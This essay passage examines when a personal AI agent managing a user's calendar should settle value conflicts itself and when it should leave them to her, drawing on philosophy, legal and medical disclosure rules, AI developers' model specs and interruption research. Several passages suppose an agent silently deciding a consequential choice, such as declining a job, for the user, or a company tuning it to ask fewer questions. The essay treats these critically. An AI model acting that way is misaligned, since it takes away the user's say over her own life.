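Lang also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard. In some conflicts, a person's desires oppose each other directly, as when a vegetarian still enjoys meat. In others, the desires are compatible in principle but can't both be satisfied on this occasion, as when someone wants to go to a hike and a concert on the only free day of a trip. Lang expects weakness of will only in the first kind. Maya's conflict is of the second kind, because leading launches and caring for her father are compatible in most months. If she says that she wants the job after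 all, her agent therefore has little reason to suspect weakness of will.

People choose Lang's adviser because they want to live up to their values, but Maya hired an agent to run her calendar. She might resent it if the agent declined a job on behalf of the person she hopes to become. The agent can more safely appeal to that hoped-for self when talking to her than when acting without her. It can treat the matter as settled if her past, present and hoped-for selves would all make the same choice, but if they disagree, picking one of them is itself a decision about her values.

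The agent also has to check whether its records describe the user's choices or its own. The log shows that Maya's call with her father was moved for a meeting eight weeks in a row, but the agent moved those calls itself, so the pattern isn't evidence of what she prefers.

### When there is no preference to find

Even a perfect record of Maya would not help if she had no preference. The standard example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. One of his students had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother, who needed him. The student could have known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, and still found neither option better.

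Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equal either. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls a choice between such options a hard choice. The small-improvement test shows what "not equal" means. When a person prefers neither of two options, A and B, the test compares B with A+, a slightly improved version of A. If A and B were equal, the person would prefer A+ to B, so if they still have no preference, A and B are not equal.

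1. The person prefers A+ to A.
2. If A and B were equal, the person would also have to prefer A+ to B.
3. If the person still has no preference between A+ and B, then A and B were not equal.

For example, Maya may not care which of two hotels she stays in. If one adds a free breakfast and she then chooses it, the hotels were equal for her. But suppose she is torn between the launch and the rehabilitation, and her manager adds $500 to the launch bonus. She would rather have the launch with the extra $500 than without it, but she is still just as torn between the launch and the rehabilitation, so the two are incommensurable for her.

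The options are incommensurable, not the values behind them. Work and family differ in kind as much on a Tuesday afternoon as over six weeks, but Maya has no trouble skipping a routine meeting when her father is in hospital. Hard choices can also be trivial. Wang gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Someone torn between them loses nothing by flipping a coin, but that would be a strange way for Sartre's student to decide.

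In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think that missing preferences are to be expected, because people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often when a choice comes up. An agent therefore cannot assume that its user already has a complete set of preferences. They argue that an assistant with a broad remit should meet the standards of a good assistant, not simply match its user's preferences. Wang replies that this doesn't eliminate hard choices, because the standards of a role can conflict too. For example, a good assistant would protect both Maya's career and her promises, which may conflict.

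### What scores, lists and records miss

Wang argues that current AI agents cannot identify hard choices, because of the way they compare options.

The most common way to compare options is a weighted sum. The agent scores each option on each value, multiplies each score by a weight for how much that value matters, and adds up the results. Either one option has a higher total or the two are equal, so the method can't represent incommensurability. If the launch and the rehabilitation tied, the extra $500 would break the tie, and the agent would accept the launch even though Maya was still torn.

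Another way is to list the undominated options. An option is undominated if no other option is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Accepting is better for Maya's career and declining is better for her father, so both stay on the list. But both options can also stay on the list when the choice is easy. If her father collapses while she is on the phone to a client, hanging up is worse for the client and better for him, so neither option dominates, but Maya wouldn't hesitate to hang up. Two options that she values equally also stay on the list. Listing the undominated options therefore rules out bad options but doesn't show whether the remaining choice is hard.

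Past choices don't reveal whether the user's values settle a decision either. If Maya went to Lisbon last summer, she may have preferred it, she may have been torn and picked it arbitrarily, or she may have been torn at first and talked herself into a preference. Her bookings look the same in each case, so an agent that learns from them will record a preference for Lisbon regardless.

That leaves the model's own uncertainty, which engineers often measure by entropy:

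H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability that the model gives to each option. An even split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, while a split of 90 to 10 has about 0.47. It would be convenient if high entropy marked the hard choices, but a model can also be evenly split because it has too little information about Maya, or because she regards the options as equal. The number doesn't separate these cases, although they call for different responses.

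The argument is strongest for programs that explicitly score their options, such as the route planner of a self-driving car. Language models don't work this way, and Wang treats them separately, suggesting that they imitate a decision-maker and don't really choose. That distinction matters less for a personal agent, because Maya's manager receives the same acceptance whether the model chose it or only predicted the words. Wang falls back on the claim that no study has shown a language model telling incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones, which is much weaker than a proof that language models can't do it.

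### Chang on making oneself

The philosopher Ruth Chang has an influential account of how Maya can decide if she has no preference. As Lang and Wang describe her view, the reasons the world gives a person sometimes don't settle a choice. The two options are then "on a par": they are in the same neighbourhood of value, but no exchange rate between the values ranks one above the other. The person can still commit to one option, and the commitment gives them a new reason. People become who they are partly through these hard choices. If Maya commits to her father, for example, she makes herself someone for whom that was the right choice.

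Wang accepts part of this, agreeing that Sartre's student would have remade himself by thinking his way to a decision and could not have done so by tossing a coin. An agent can always pick an option, but no known technology lets it revise its own aims as people do, so in Wang's sense it cannot resolve a hard choice. Chang thinks that something is wrong with flipping a coin even over a small choice, such as Lisbon or Barcelona, but Wang does not.

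On this view, accurately predicting Maya's choice is the wrong test for an agent that decides about the launch for her. Suppose it correctly predicts that she would have stayed with her father, and declines for her. She gets the outcome she would have chosen, but she never made the commitment, and she may keep wondering whether she would have gone. Chang concludes that in a hard choice "a machine should halt its processing and await human input". Wang finds this too sweeping, since a car can't stop for every hard choice on the road, and whether such choices always belong to the user is a separate question from whether the user has a preference.

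### Ignorance and labels

Epistemicists, a minority of the philosophers who work on the subject, deny that hard choices exist in this sense. They think that one option is better, or the two are equal, and that the person just doesn't know which. Wang points out that the student's choice stays hard even if he can foresee all the consequences, but an epistemicist can answer that knowing what will happen is different from knowing which outcome is better. Wang does not try to refute epistemicism.

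An agent's designer can mostly leave this dispute open. If Maya can't tell which option is better after a week of thinking about her own life, her agent is unlikely to infer the answer from her calendar. The dispute matters more for what the agent does next. New information or a good adviser might reveal the answer if Maya just doesn't know it, but if there is no answer yet, more facts about flights will only postpone the decision.

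Wang grants that a language model could in theory learn to label hard choices from examples, without having to find anything hard itself, but expects problems with the data. Records of behaviour rarely distinguish incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones. Most people have never come across the distinction, so they could not label examples reliably, and the few experts who could would not be representative of everyone else.

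Labelling may be less of a problem than Wang suggests. People don't need the word "incommensurable" to say whether an extra $500 would decide the matter, so researchers could collect labels by putting the small-improvement test in ordinary language. A reliable label would also be enough for a personal agent, since its job is to notice that Maya has to choose.

The harder problem is that the labels would describe people in general. Most people probably find it hard to choose between a promotion and caring for a sick parent, but Maya may not, and she may struggle with a choice that her colleagues would make quickly. Ahn and colleagues' results suggest that language models predict the average answer fairly well but miss most of what is particular to the individual.

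### Several weights in place of one

Wang's own proposal starts from an idea of the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare someone facing a hard choice to a jury whose members rank the options in different but reasonable ways. An agent could copy this by scoring the options with several sets of weights. If every set favours the same option, the agent has a preference to act on; otherwise, the choice is hard. Engineers call a group of models like this an ensemble, but ensembles usually vote or average rather than require unanimity.

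Here is how it might work for the launch, with invented scores out of 10. Accepting scores 8 for career and 3 for care, and declining scores 4 and 7. Suppose that any career weight w from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable for Maya, with care taking the rest. An option's total is then

w × career + (1 − w) × care

| Option | Career | Care | Total at w = 0.4 | Total at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
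| Decline | 4 | 7 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Accept with a better bonus | 8.5 | 3 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Lead the launch partly remotely | 7 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

Declining scores higher at a weight of 0.4 and accepting scores higher at 0.6. Because the result depends on the weight, the agent should raise the conflict with the user. A better bonus that raises the career score for accepting to 8.5 doesn't change which option wins at either weight, so the choice passes the small-improvement test.

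An agent that uses a single weight of 0.51 would instead accept the job without saying anything to Maya, because accepting scores 5.55 and declining scores 5.47. At a weight of exactly 0.5, both options score 5.5, and the better bonus would be enough to make the agent accept.

In the last row, the agent has found a good compromise, a partly remote lead, which scores higher than both original options at either end of the range. Because the totals change linearly with the weight, it also scores higher everywhere in between, so the agent has no tradeoff to bring back to Maya. A list of undominated options would still have kept all three, because accepting is better than the compromise for Maya's career and declining is better for her father. The agent may still need her permission to send the proposal, and it has to check that the client would agree to it.

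With two options, there is a shortcut. If accepting gains g points for career and loses l points for care, it wins when

w > l / (g + l)

For the launch, both g and l are 4, so the tipping point is 0.5, which is inside the range. For the weekly clash, suppose that taking the meeting gains 0.5 points for career, while moving the call again loses 2 points for care. The tipping point is then 0.8, and the call scores higher at every weight in the range, so the agent can protect it without asking.

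The shortcut also shows that the ensemble can identify hard choices but not which ones are worth asking the user about, because the tipping point depends on the ratio of the gain to the loss and not on their size. Suppose one train gets Maya to work ten minutes earlier and another lets her drop off her father's groceries, with 0.04 points at stake on each side. The tipping point is again 0.5, so the ensemble flags the choice of train as readily as the choice about the launch.

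### Where the range comes from

Wang describes the ensemble but does not build or test it, and the range of weights may be the hardest part to build. The scores are also guesses. If Maya could fly home often enough to raise accepting's score for care from 3 to 4.5, accepting would win at both ends of the range, so a modest error in that score could make the agent miss the conflict.

The agent could estimate a range for Maya's career weight from her past choices. Suppose she once gave up a weekend with her father for a client pitch that gained 3 points for career and lost 2 for care. By the formula, this choice fits a career weight above 0.4. Suppose she also turned down a posting abroad that would have gained 2 points for career and lost 3 for care, which fits a weight below 0.6. Together, the two choices give the example's range of 0.4 to 0.6.

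But this calculation assumes that she had a preference each time, when she may have been torn and just picked an option. It also assumes that Maya has one true weight that the agent hasn't found yet, so each new choice narrows the range. If her next choice fits only a weight above 0.55, the range shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.6, and the agent accepts the launch for her, though she may be as torn as ever. Wang's range, by contrast, is supposed to hold all the weights that are reasonable for her, and more data need not narrow it.

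Running a language model many times and counting its answers would take less work, but the spread of answers would partly reflect the model's sensitivity to wording. Using a range taken from other users would again put an average person's values in place of this user's.

The agent could ask Maya directly, which is the best source, how much better the offer would have to be for her to accept without hesitation, and how much worse for her to refuse without hesitation. The gap between her answers shows how wide her range is. These questions are easier to answer than a request for a weight, but they take more thought than "do you want the job?", so they are worth asking only if the answers will help with later conflicts. The answers also go out of date, and a range from before her father's stroke would be a poor guide now. The agent could keep a weight for each of the selves that Lang describes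 and act without asking her only when all the weights lead to the same choice.

The width of the range determines which choices the ensemble settles, wherever the range comes from. If the range is a single value, the ensemble is a weighted sum and settles everything except exact ties. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the ensemble flags every pair in which neither option dominates, as a list would, and the agent asks Maya about nearly every errand. Between these extremes, a small change to the range can change the outcome. A company that wanted its agent to ask fewer questions could raise the bottom of the range from 0.4 to 0.51, and the agent would accept the launch without asking her.

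## Deciding which conflicts are reserved for the user

A range of weights can show how far Maya's values favour one option, but not who should choose. Suppose her agent could correctly predict 99 out of 100 of her choices in cases like the launch. Would it still be wrong for the agent to decline the job on her behalf, given the small risk of error?

A reserved decision is one that stays with the user even when the agent could guess the answer well. It isn't obvious that any decisions should be reserved. If Maya gets the outcome she would have picked and avoids an unpleasant evening of thinking about it, it is hard to say what she has lost.

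### The argument for reserving a decision

The argument has three premises:

1. Some choices shape who a person is and what they owe to those close to them.
2. Such a choice is theirs only if they make it.
3. A correct guess does not make it theirs.

The launch clearly counts as a choice of this kind. Leading it could change the direction of Maya's career and would break a promise to her father. A single meeting that displaces the weekly call doesn't count, since by Friday she will have forgotten what time they spoke. But repeated conflicts can add up to a large change that nobody chose, for example if the call loses its regular hour over eight weeks and the two of them drift into talking less.

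Nearly every choice shapes a person a little, so the premise describes a difference of degree, and a practical test has to set a cutoff.

It is harder to show that Maya has to make a choice herself, because six weeks away would change her life in much the same way whoever accepted the job. In his 1986 lecture *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave one reason to care who chooses. He wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would probably pick a better one, because the present is supposed to express what he thinks of her. Staying home for the rehabilitation is similar, because Maya's father learns that she put him first if she turned the job down herself, but only what her agent predicted if it turned the job down without asking her. Little of this applies when a single meeting clashes with the call, because her father wants to talk to her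 and doesn't care who declined the meeting.

People do adopt some choices they didn't make, though. If Maya reads that her agent has booked the later train and thinks "good", that decision can become hers because she could still change the ticket. She can't adopt the refusal of the launch once her manager has given the job to somebody else, because she can then only approve or regret it. So the premise should allow that a choice can become the user's own afterwards if she learns of it while she can still reverse it.

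David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) distinguishes between autonomy as living in line with one's own deep commitments and autonomy as having the say. An agent that correctly guesses what Maya would have agreed to can protect her commitments, but she still has no say in the decision. On this account, an agent that rightly declines the launch leaves her with a life that suits her but takes away her say over it. An agent that rightly protects the weekly call also takes away a say, but one she would gladly give up. Chang's view that people partly make themselves through hard choices supports the same conclusion about the launch.

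This premise applies only to an agent's guesses. If Maya had decided on the day of the stroke that no job would take her away, and had written that to a friend, an agent that found the message and declined the launch would be carrying out her decision. It would still be wise to check that she hasn't changed her mind, but a one-line message would be enough.

Many people would expect Maya to be angry at an agent that answered her manager for her, even if it answered correctly. That reaction is weaker evidence for the argument than it seems, because she might be angry that the agent risked her career on a guess, and nobody has much experience of a guesser who is nearly always right. Relatives who guess what a patient would want are wrong about a third of the time. As long as agents guess about as badly, someone who worries about errors and someone who worries about whose decision it is will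 both tell the agent to ask. They would disagree only if predictions became much better.

The three premises also aren't quite enough to conclude that the agent should ask. The argument needs a fourth premise, that having the choice is worth more to Maya than being free of it, and most of the opposing case is about this premise.

### What lawyers leave to the client

Lawyers act on behalf of their clients, and their professional rules divide the decisions between lawyer and client. Under Rule 1.2 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most US states follow in some form, a lawyer must abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of the case and must consult the client about the means. The rule also reserves particular decisions for the client: whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

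According to the official comments on the rule, clients normally defer to their lawyers on technical and tactical matters, while lawyers usually defer to their clients on expense and on concern for third persons who might suffer. Maya's father is one of those third persons, so an agent that treats the time of the call as a technical matter is wrongly making a decision that should be left to her.

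Under Rule 1.4, on communication, a lawyer who receives a settlement offer must promptly tell the client what it contains, unless the client has already made clear which offers are acceptable or has authorised the lawyer to answer. The lawyer may rely on authority given in advance until circumstances change materially or the client withdraws it. If a decision can't wait, as in the middle of a trial, the lawyer may act first and must tell the client afterwards.

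An agent could copy most of this. The launch offer resembles a settlement offer because it comes from outside and commits the user if the agent accepts it, so the agent should pass it on even if it is sure of the answer. The advance authority is equivalent to a standing rule, and the condition about changed circumstances is useful. If Maya told her agent last year to accept any chance to lead a launch, that instruction no longer applies after her father's stroke.

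The US Supreme Court relied on a premise similar to the one about correct guesses in *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018). Robert McCoy, on trial for three murders, insisted that he was innocent. His lawyer thought the evidence was overwhelming and told the jury that McCoy was guilty, hoping to save him from a death sentence. The court ordered a new trial without asking whether the lawyer's strategy had worsened the outcome, because the client had the right to decide whether to maintain his innocence. The parallel isn't exact, because McCoy had told his lawyer what he wanted, while Maya hasn't told her agent anything about the launch.

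A lawyer can separate objectives from means because the client has a clear objective, such as keeping a house or staying out of prison, and most other things can be treated as means to it. Maya's agent has no single objective to work from. Moving the call is a means of getting her to a meeting, but the call is also part of what she works for. A lawyer can also learn a list of four or five decisions reserved for the client, because trials have the same parts every time. An agent that makes hundreds of small choices a day will keep facing kinds of choices that are not on any list.

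### What doctors must disclose

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court decided what doctors have to tell their patients before treatment. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was small, was expecting a large baby. Such births carried a 9 to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her obstetrician didn't mention it, because the chance of serious harm to the baby was much smaller and because she thought women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and Montgomery's son was left severely disabled.

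Under earlier law, doctors could generally withhold a risk if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. The court replaced this with a test of material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The obstetrician stayed silent partly because she correctly predicted what Montgomery would choose, but under the new test that prediction was a reason to tell her about the risk.

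An agent is well suited to apply both halves of the test. The first half covers what people in general would care about, which an agent can often tell. The second covers what matters to Maya in particular. Most people would let an agent cancel a piano tuner to make room for a client, but if the piano was her mother's and Maya has written about it often, the agent should know that she would mind.

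However, the test would require far too many disclosures if it applied to everything an agent does. Suppose an agent makes 300 small choices a day, and a reasonable user would attach some significance to one in twenty. The agent would have to bring her 15 matters a day. A hospital avoids this because a patient consents to an operation as a whole, and the surgeon then makes hundreds of small choices within it. Managing a calendar doesn't divide into operations with a clear beginning and end. The patient is also already in the room, while the calendar's user is usually doing something else.

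Doctors also use the term "preference-sensitive care" for treatment choices that the medical evidence leaves open, where reasonable patients choose differently because they care about different things. A woman with early breast cancer, for example, can often have the lump removed and follow it with radiotherapy, or have the whole breast removed, with similar chances of survival. The decision goes to her because the medical evidence doesn't favour either option.

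Doctors are poor at guessing what patients want. In *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn report that doctors believed 71% of breast cancer patients would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, while 7% of patients did. Such errors are a good reason to ask patients, but they don't support the stronger view that the choice should stay with the patient even when the doctor's guess is right.

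Preference-sensitive care depends on decades of research. Researchers have followed patients through both treatments and found that survival is similar and preferences differ. No comparable research exists for promotions and family calls, so an agent has to judge for itself whether reasonable people would disagree, and it has to do this for much smaller and more frequent choices.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

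OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company rewrote on 29 October 2026, describes how it wants its GPT models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the five values in the new version is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

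*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage closest to the argument for reserved decisions. In that passage, OpenAI tells GPT to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or to more time to think, since someone might, for example, come to regret an angry email. GPT may raise such points with the user, but it must not treat its forecast of the user's choice as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI thus accepts that a correct guess doesn't make the choice the user's own. Its stated reason is that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism.

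The practical guidance is less demanding. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, GPT should state its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when a matter is unclear, sensitive or expensive. In OpenAI's example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details on a bill have changed. GPT should also keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and should not store a one-off request as a lasting preference. If Maya once asked her agent to move the call because a client was in trouble, the agent should not treat that request as a rule for moving calls.

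An agent following these instructions would probably ask the user about the launch, which is clearly sensitive. It probably wouldn't ask about the weekly call, because each clash is clear and harmless and costs no money. Mowshowitz complains that several reasons already support the answers to many of the new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The complaint applies to the bill with new bank details, which looks like fraud, so any sensible assistant would ask about it. An example in which a bill competes with something else the user cares about would have been more useful.

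Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The company wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. Claude may voice a concern about such a decision but should then go along with it. This protects a decision Maya has made, but it is less clear how it applies to one she doesn't know she is facing.

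Askell and colleagues recognise that stopping during a long task to wait for a person can take a lot of time. They want Claude to look for ways to avoid that delay, such as finding a way to ask someone a question, making its choices clear and reversible, and working on something else in the meantime. They also want it to take special care before a destructive action, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the time. Maya's agent could follow this by sending its question about the launch and checking flights while it waits. But the guidance is mostly about damage that can't be undone, and moving the call can always be reversed.

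OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users can change, so a user who wants fewer questions can presumably tell GPT to make more choices itself.

### Forethought's limit on challenges

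Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a note with draft text that AI developers could adopt. The draft describes the AI as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". When a decision is unusually consequential, the AI can question whether the user should make it quickly, alone or with the information at hand.

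Forethought compared its own ideal answers to four requests for advice with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models often went straight into a detailed analysis when they should have stepped back. For example, a product manager says that he is "feeling the itch" to leave his job and asks for options. In Forethought's ideal answer, the AI lists some, then asks why he wants to leave, because boredom and a wish for more meaningful work would lead to different next steps.

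Forethought would keep this kind of questioning for high-stakes decisions, since it could annoy people if it came unwanted or too often. The draft suggests asking whether the user would thank the adviser for the challenge, either now or in hindsight. The adviser should also back off when the user has heard the challenge and wants to go on. In another example, an executive replies that there is no time for a better process, and the adviser accepts this and recommends a decision.

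The author spent a couple of days on the note and calls its conclusions very tentative, and no users tried the ideal answers. The limit is sensible for an adviser, because the product manager still decides about his job if the adviser withholds a challenge. It is riskier for an agent, because if Maya's agent withholds a question, it makes the decision for her. So the prospect of annoying her is a good reason to withhold a comment about a choice she is already making, but a weaker reason to make the choice for her.

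The hindsight check does carry over. Maya may well be annoyed by a question about the launch in the middle of a meeting and still be glad that evening that the agent asked. She will probably never be glad it asked about a single half-hour clash.

### The case for letting the agent decide

Delegating a choice can be an exercise of autonomy. Cass Sunstein defends this view in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), arguing that people have limited time and attention, and that someone who delegates a decision may be using their freedom to concentrate on what matters more to them. Insisting that they choose anyway is a kind of paternalism. Suppose Maya tells her agent, "When work and Dad clash, do what you think best. I trust you." If the agent keeps returning these conflicts to her because it considers them too personal to delegate, it is overriding a decision she made about her own life, even if it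 means to protect her autonomy.

Many patients want to delegate in this way. *Not All Patients Want to Participate in Decision Making* (Levinson et al., 2005) reports a survey of 2,765 US adults, in which 96% wanted their doctors to offer them choices and ask for their opinions, but 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. About half therefore wanted to be consulted without having to decide.

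Choosing can also hurt the person who chooses. For *Tragic Choices* (2009), Botti, Orfali and Iyengar interviewed American and French parents whose newborns had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents had to make the decision themselves, while in France the doctors made it unless the parents objected. The American parents expressed more guilt, doubt and anger, and some kept wondering what would have happened if they had chosen differently. The French parents grieved too, but more of them described the death as inevitable.

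The two countries differ in many other ways, so the researchers also ran experiments in which people imagined such a case. Again, people who had to make the choice felt worse than people who read that the doctors had made it. The researchers attribute the difference to the feeling of having personally caused the outcome.

*The Effect on Surrogates of Making Treatment Decisions for Others* (Wendler and Rid, 2011) reviewed 40 studies of relatives who make medical decisions for adult patients. Having to decide caused at least a third of the relatives emotional distress, which often lasted months and sometimes years.

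This evidence counts directly against the assumption that owning a choice is worth the distress it can cause. Maya may resent declining the launch whenever a colleague wins a promotion, or blame herself for the rest of her life if she accepts and her father recovers badly. An agent that quietly decided for her might spare her that, so anyone who thinks she should still make the choice herself needs to justify that to her.

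Still, the French parents were in a very different position from a user whose agent acts silently. They knew that doctors were making the decision, and they could object. The doctors also had an authority that Maya's agent lacks. Maya could hardly comfort herself that the matter was out of her hands when software she had set up sent the refusal under her name. And when interviewers asked the American parents whether they would rather have left the choice to the doctors, all of them said no, as Iyengar recalled in a 2010 talk.

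Some tradeoffs also offend people who have to state them. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues had people read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Readers thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he then saved the boy. When the choice was between the lives of two boys, long deliberation made him look better.

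An agent puts Maya in the first situation if it asks how large a bonus would make her miss her father's rehabilitation. Asking whether she wants to keep her promise to him or take on the launch is closer to the second. The agent may therefore be unable to find her range of weights by asking how much better the offer would have to be, because she may take the question as an insult and refuse to answer.

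But it isn't a reason for the agent to settle the launch without her. The most offensive questions often have obvious answers. If a market research company offers Maya $200 for an hour when she is due at the clinic, almost anyone in her position would refuse without hesitating, so the agent can decline without asking.

The best reading of this evidence is that Maya's agent may make a reserved decision only if she has handed it over. She has to know roughly what she is handing over and be able to take it back. Telling the agent "You decide about the launch" meets that condition, but a box she ticked when she installed it, months before the stroke, does not. The agent can also tell her about the choice and recommend an option that she can simply accept, which is what most of Levinson and colleagues' respondents wanted.

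### A test for reserving a decision

An agent can ask four questions about a conflict:

1. **Lasting effect.** Will the choice still matter to the user in a year, when she can no longer cheaply reverse it?
2. **Close relationships.** Would someone close to her take the choice as a sign of how much they matter to her?
3. **Reasonable people divided.** Would reasonable people in her position choose differently? If not, does the agent know of something that makes this user likely to differ from them?
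4. **Standing rule.** Has she given an instruction that covers the case, and do the circumstances in which she gave it still hold?

A decision is reserved for the user if it meets three conditions. First, it must have a lasting effect or affect someone close to her, since either is enough to make the choice matter in the way the argument requires. Second, reasonable people must disagree about it, or there must be a sign that this user is unusual. Otherwise, the agent has little reason to think there is anything for her to decide. Third, no standing rule may cover it. The launch meets all three conditions and has both kinds of effect.

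Here is the test applied to six other conflicts in Maya's life:

| Conflict | Lasting effect | Close relationship | People divided | Standing rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A half-hour meeting lands on this week's call | No | Hardly | Yes | None | Settle and report |
| The call is about to move for the ninth week in a row | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | None | Reserved |
| Her brother asks to borrow $2,000 that she is saving for a course | No | Yes | Yes | None | Reserved |
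| She can raise her pension contributions for good or keep the money for travel | Yes | No | Yes | None | Reserved |
| Her father goes into hospital overnight, and she has a routine meeting at nine | No | Yes | No | None | Settle and report |
| A conference falls on a cousin's wedding, and she has told the agent that family weddings come first | No | Yes | Yes | Covers it | Settle and report |

The first two cases involve the same call and the same kind of meeting, but the agent gets different results because in the second it applies the test to the whole run of changes. This is why it has to keep count of them. It should then ask Maya about the regular hour rather than this Tuesday.

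The brother's loan shows why a spending limit is a poor substitute for the test. An agent with access to Maya's account might be free to spend $2,000 on a laptop she needs, but the loan is reserved for her because her brother will remember whether she helped him. The agent doesn't have to interrupt her at once for a reserved decision, and this one can wait a day.

The pension decision is reserved for the user only because it fixes her contribution for good. If she could change the contribution every month, the agent could pick a sensible figure and tell her.

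Whether reasonable people would disagree is the easiest question to get wrong. An agent can estimate this from what people generally say about such choices, but a model that predicts the average answer well may still misjudge how widely people differ. It may also mistake its own confidence for agreement among people. A model that nearly always favours work would predict little disagreement about the launch, so the test would allow it to accept.

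Standing rules also fail for the more ordinary reason that the user didn't have every case in mind. Maya's rule settles the clash between the wedding and the conference. But if the wedding falls on the day of her father's surgery, both are family commitments, so the rule doesn't help and the agent has to ask her.

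## Weighing the cost of interruption against the benefit of asking

The test for reserved decisions leaves most of Maya's conflicts to her agent, but the agent will still be unsure about some. Asking her would end the doubt but interrupt her. To decide whether a single question is worth asking, the agent has to weigh the disruption to her against the harm a wrong guess could do.

The user needs half a minute to read the question and reply. The interruption takes up further time and attention and causes strain. This interruption cost is harder to measure, and the best-known figure for it is based on a misreading.

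### Twenty-three minutes

For *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), Mark, Gonzalez and Harris shadowed 24 managers, analysts and developers at an outsourcing company for three days each, timing everything they did. On average, the workers spent 11 minutes on a project before switching, and 57% of these stretches ended in an interruption. They returned to 77% of the interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds.

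UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, which summarises a Forbes article, repeats the well-known claim that people need over 23 minutes to "fully regain focus" after an interruption. In *The Challenges of Multitasking*, a talk about her research, Mark (2008) gives 23 minutes and 15 seconds as the average time before people went back to the interrupted work, during which they worked on about two other projects. It doesn't measure how long they needed to concentrate again once they had returned. People caused about 44% of the interruptions themselves, for example by leaving their desk or checking email.

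Most absences in the 2005 study were probably much shorter than the average. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the average, which suggests that a few very long absences pulled the average up.

An experiment gives a better idea of what the interruption itself does. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, mostly German students, play a personnel manager with an inbox to clear. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with a question about every two minutes. Not counting time spent on the questions, they took 22.8 minutes per round without interruptions and 20.3 to 20.6 minutes with them. They made no more errors, though they wrote slightly shorter emails. But their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to over 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration and effort.

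People apparently make up for interruptions by hurrying, at least for 20 minutes. If so, a question can add to Maya's stress even when she finishes her work on time. But *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper, reports that interruptions made tasks take longer and had no effect on stress.

The longest delays come from a field study, *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007), which logged the computer use of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. When someone switched to their email within 15 seconds of an alert, the researchers counted the alert as the cause. After switching, people took nine or ten minutes on average to return to any of the programs they had left, and about another 16 to resume the task. They tended to stay in the inbox and open other messages, without realising how much time this took. However,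 the logs can't show what people would have done without the alert, and everyone the researchers interviewed also checked email unprompted.

Most of that time went on things other than the alert. Maya's agent could probably spare her much of it by letting her answer from the lock screen instead of an inbox full of other people's requests.

### Waiting for a break

The cost of an interruption also depends on when it comes. Iqbal and Bailey, cited by Iqbal and Horvitz, found that people took longer to resume a task, and felt worse, when interrupted during a period of high mental workload. *Designing for the Moment* (2026), a review of research on brief digital prompts, reports that interruptions feel less disruptive at a breakpoint, where one part of a task ends and the next begins.

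Recent studies of AI assistants mostly agree. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, gave 15 professional programmers an assistant that offered unprompted suggestions, and recorded 229 offers over five days. The programmers opened 52% of the suggestions that came after a commit, when a programmer saves a finished piece of work. They opened 31% of those that came just after they had rejected one of the assistant's edits, and dismissed 62%.

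These offers differed in content as well as timing. After a commit, the assistant offered to review the finished code, while after a rejected edit it offered more help with something the programmer had just turned down. One participant said this felt "like advertisement". Use also fell from 18 machines to 8 by the fifth day, so the later results come from the people who kept using the assistant.

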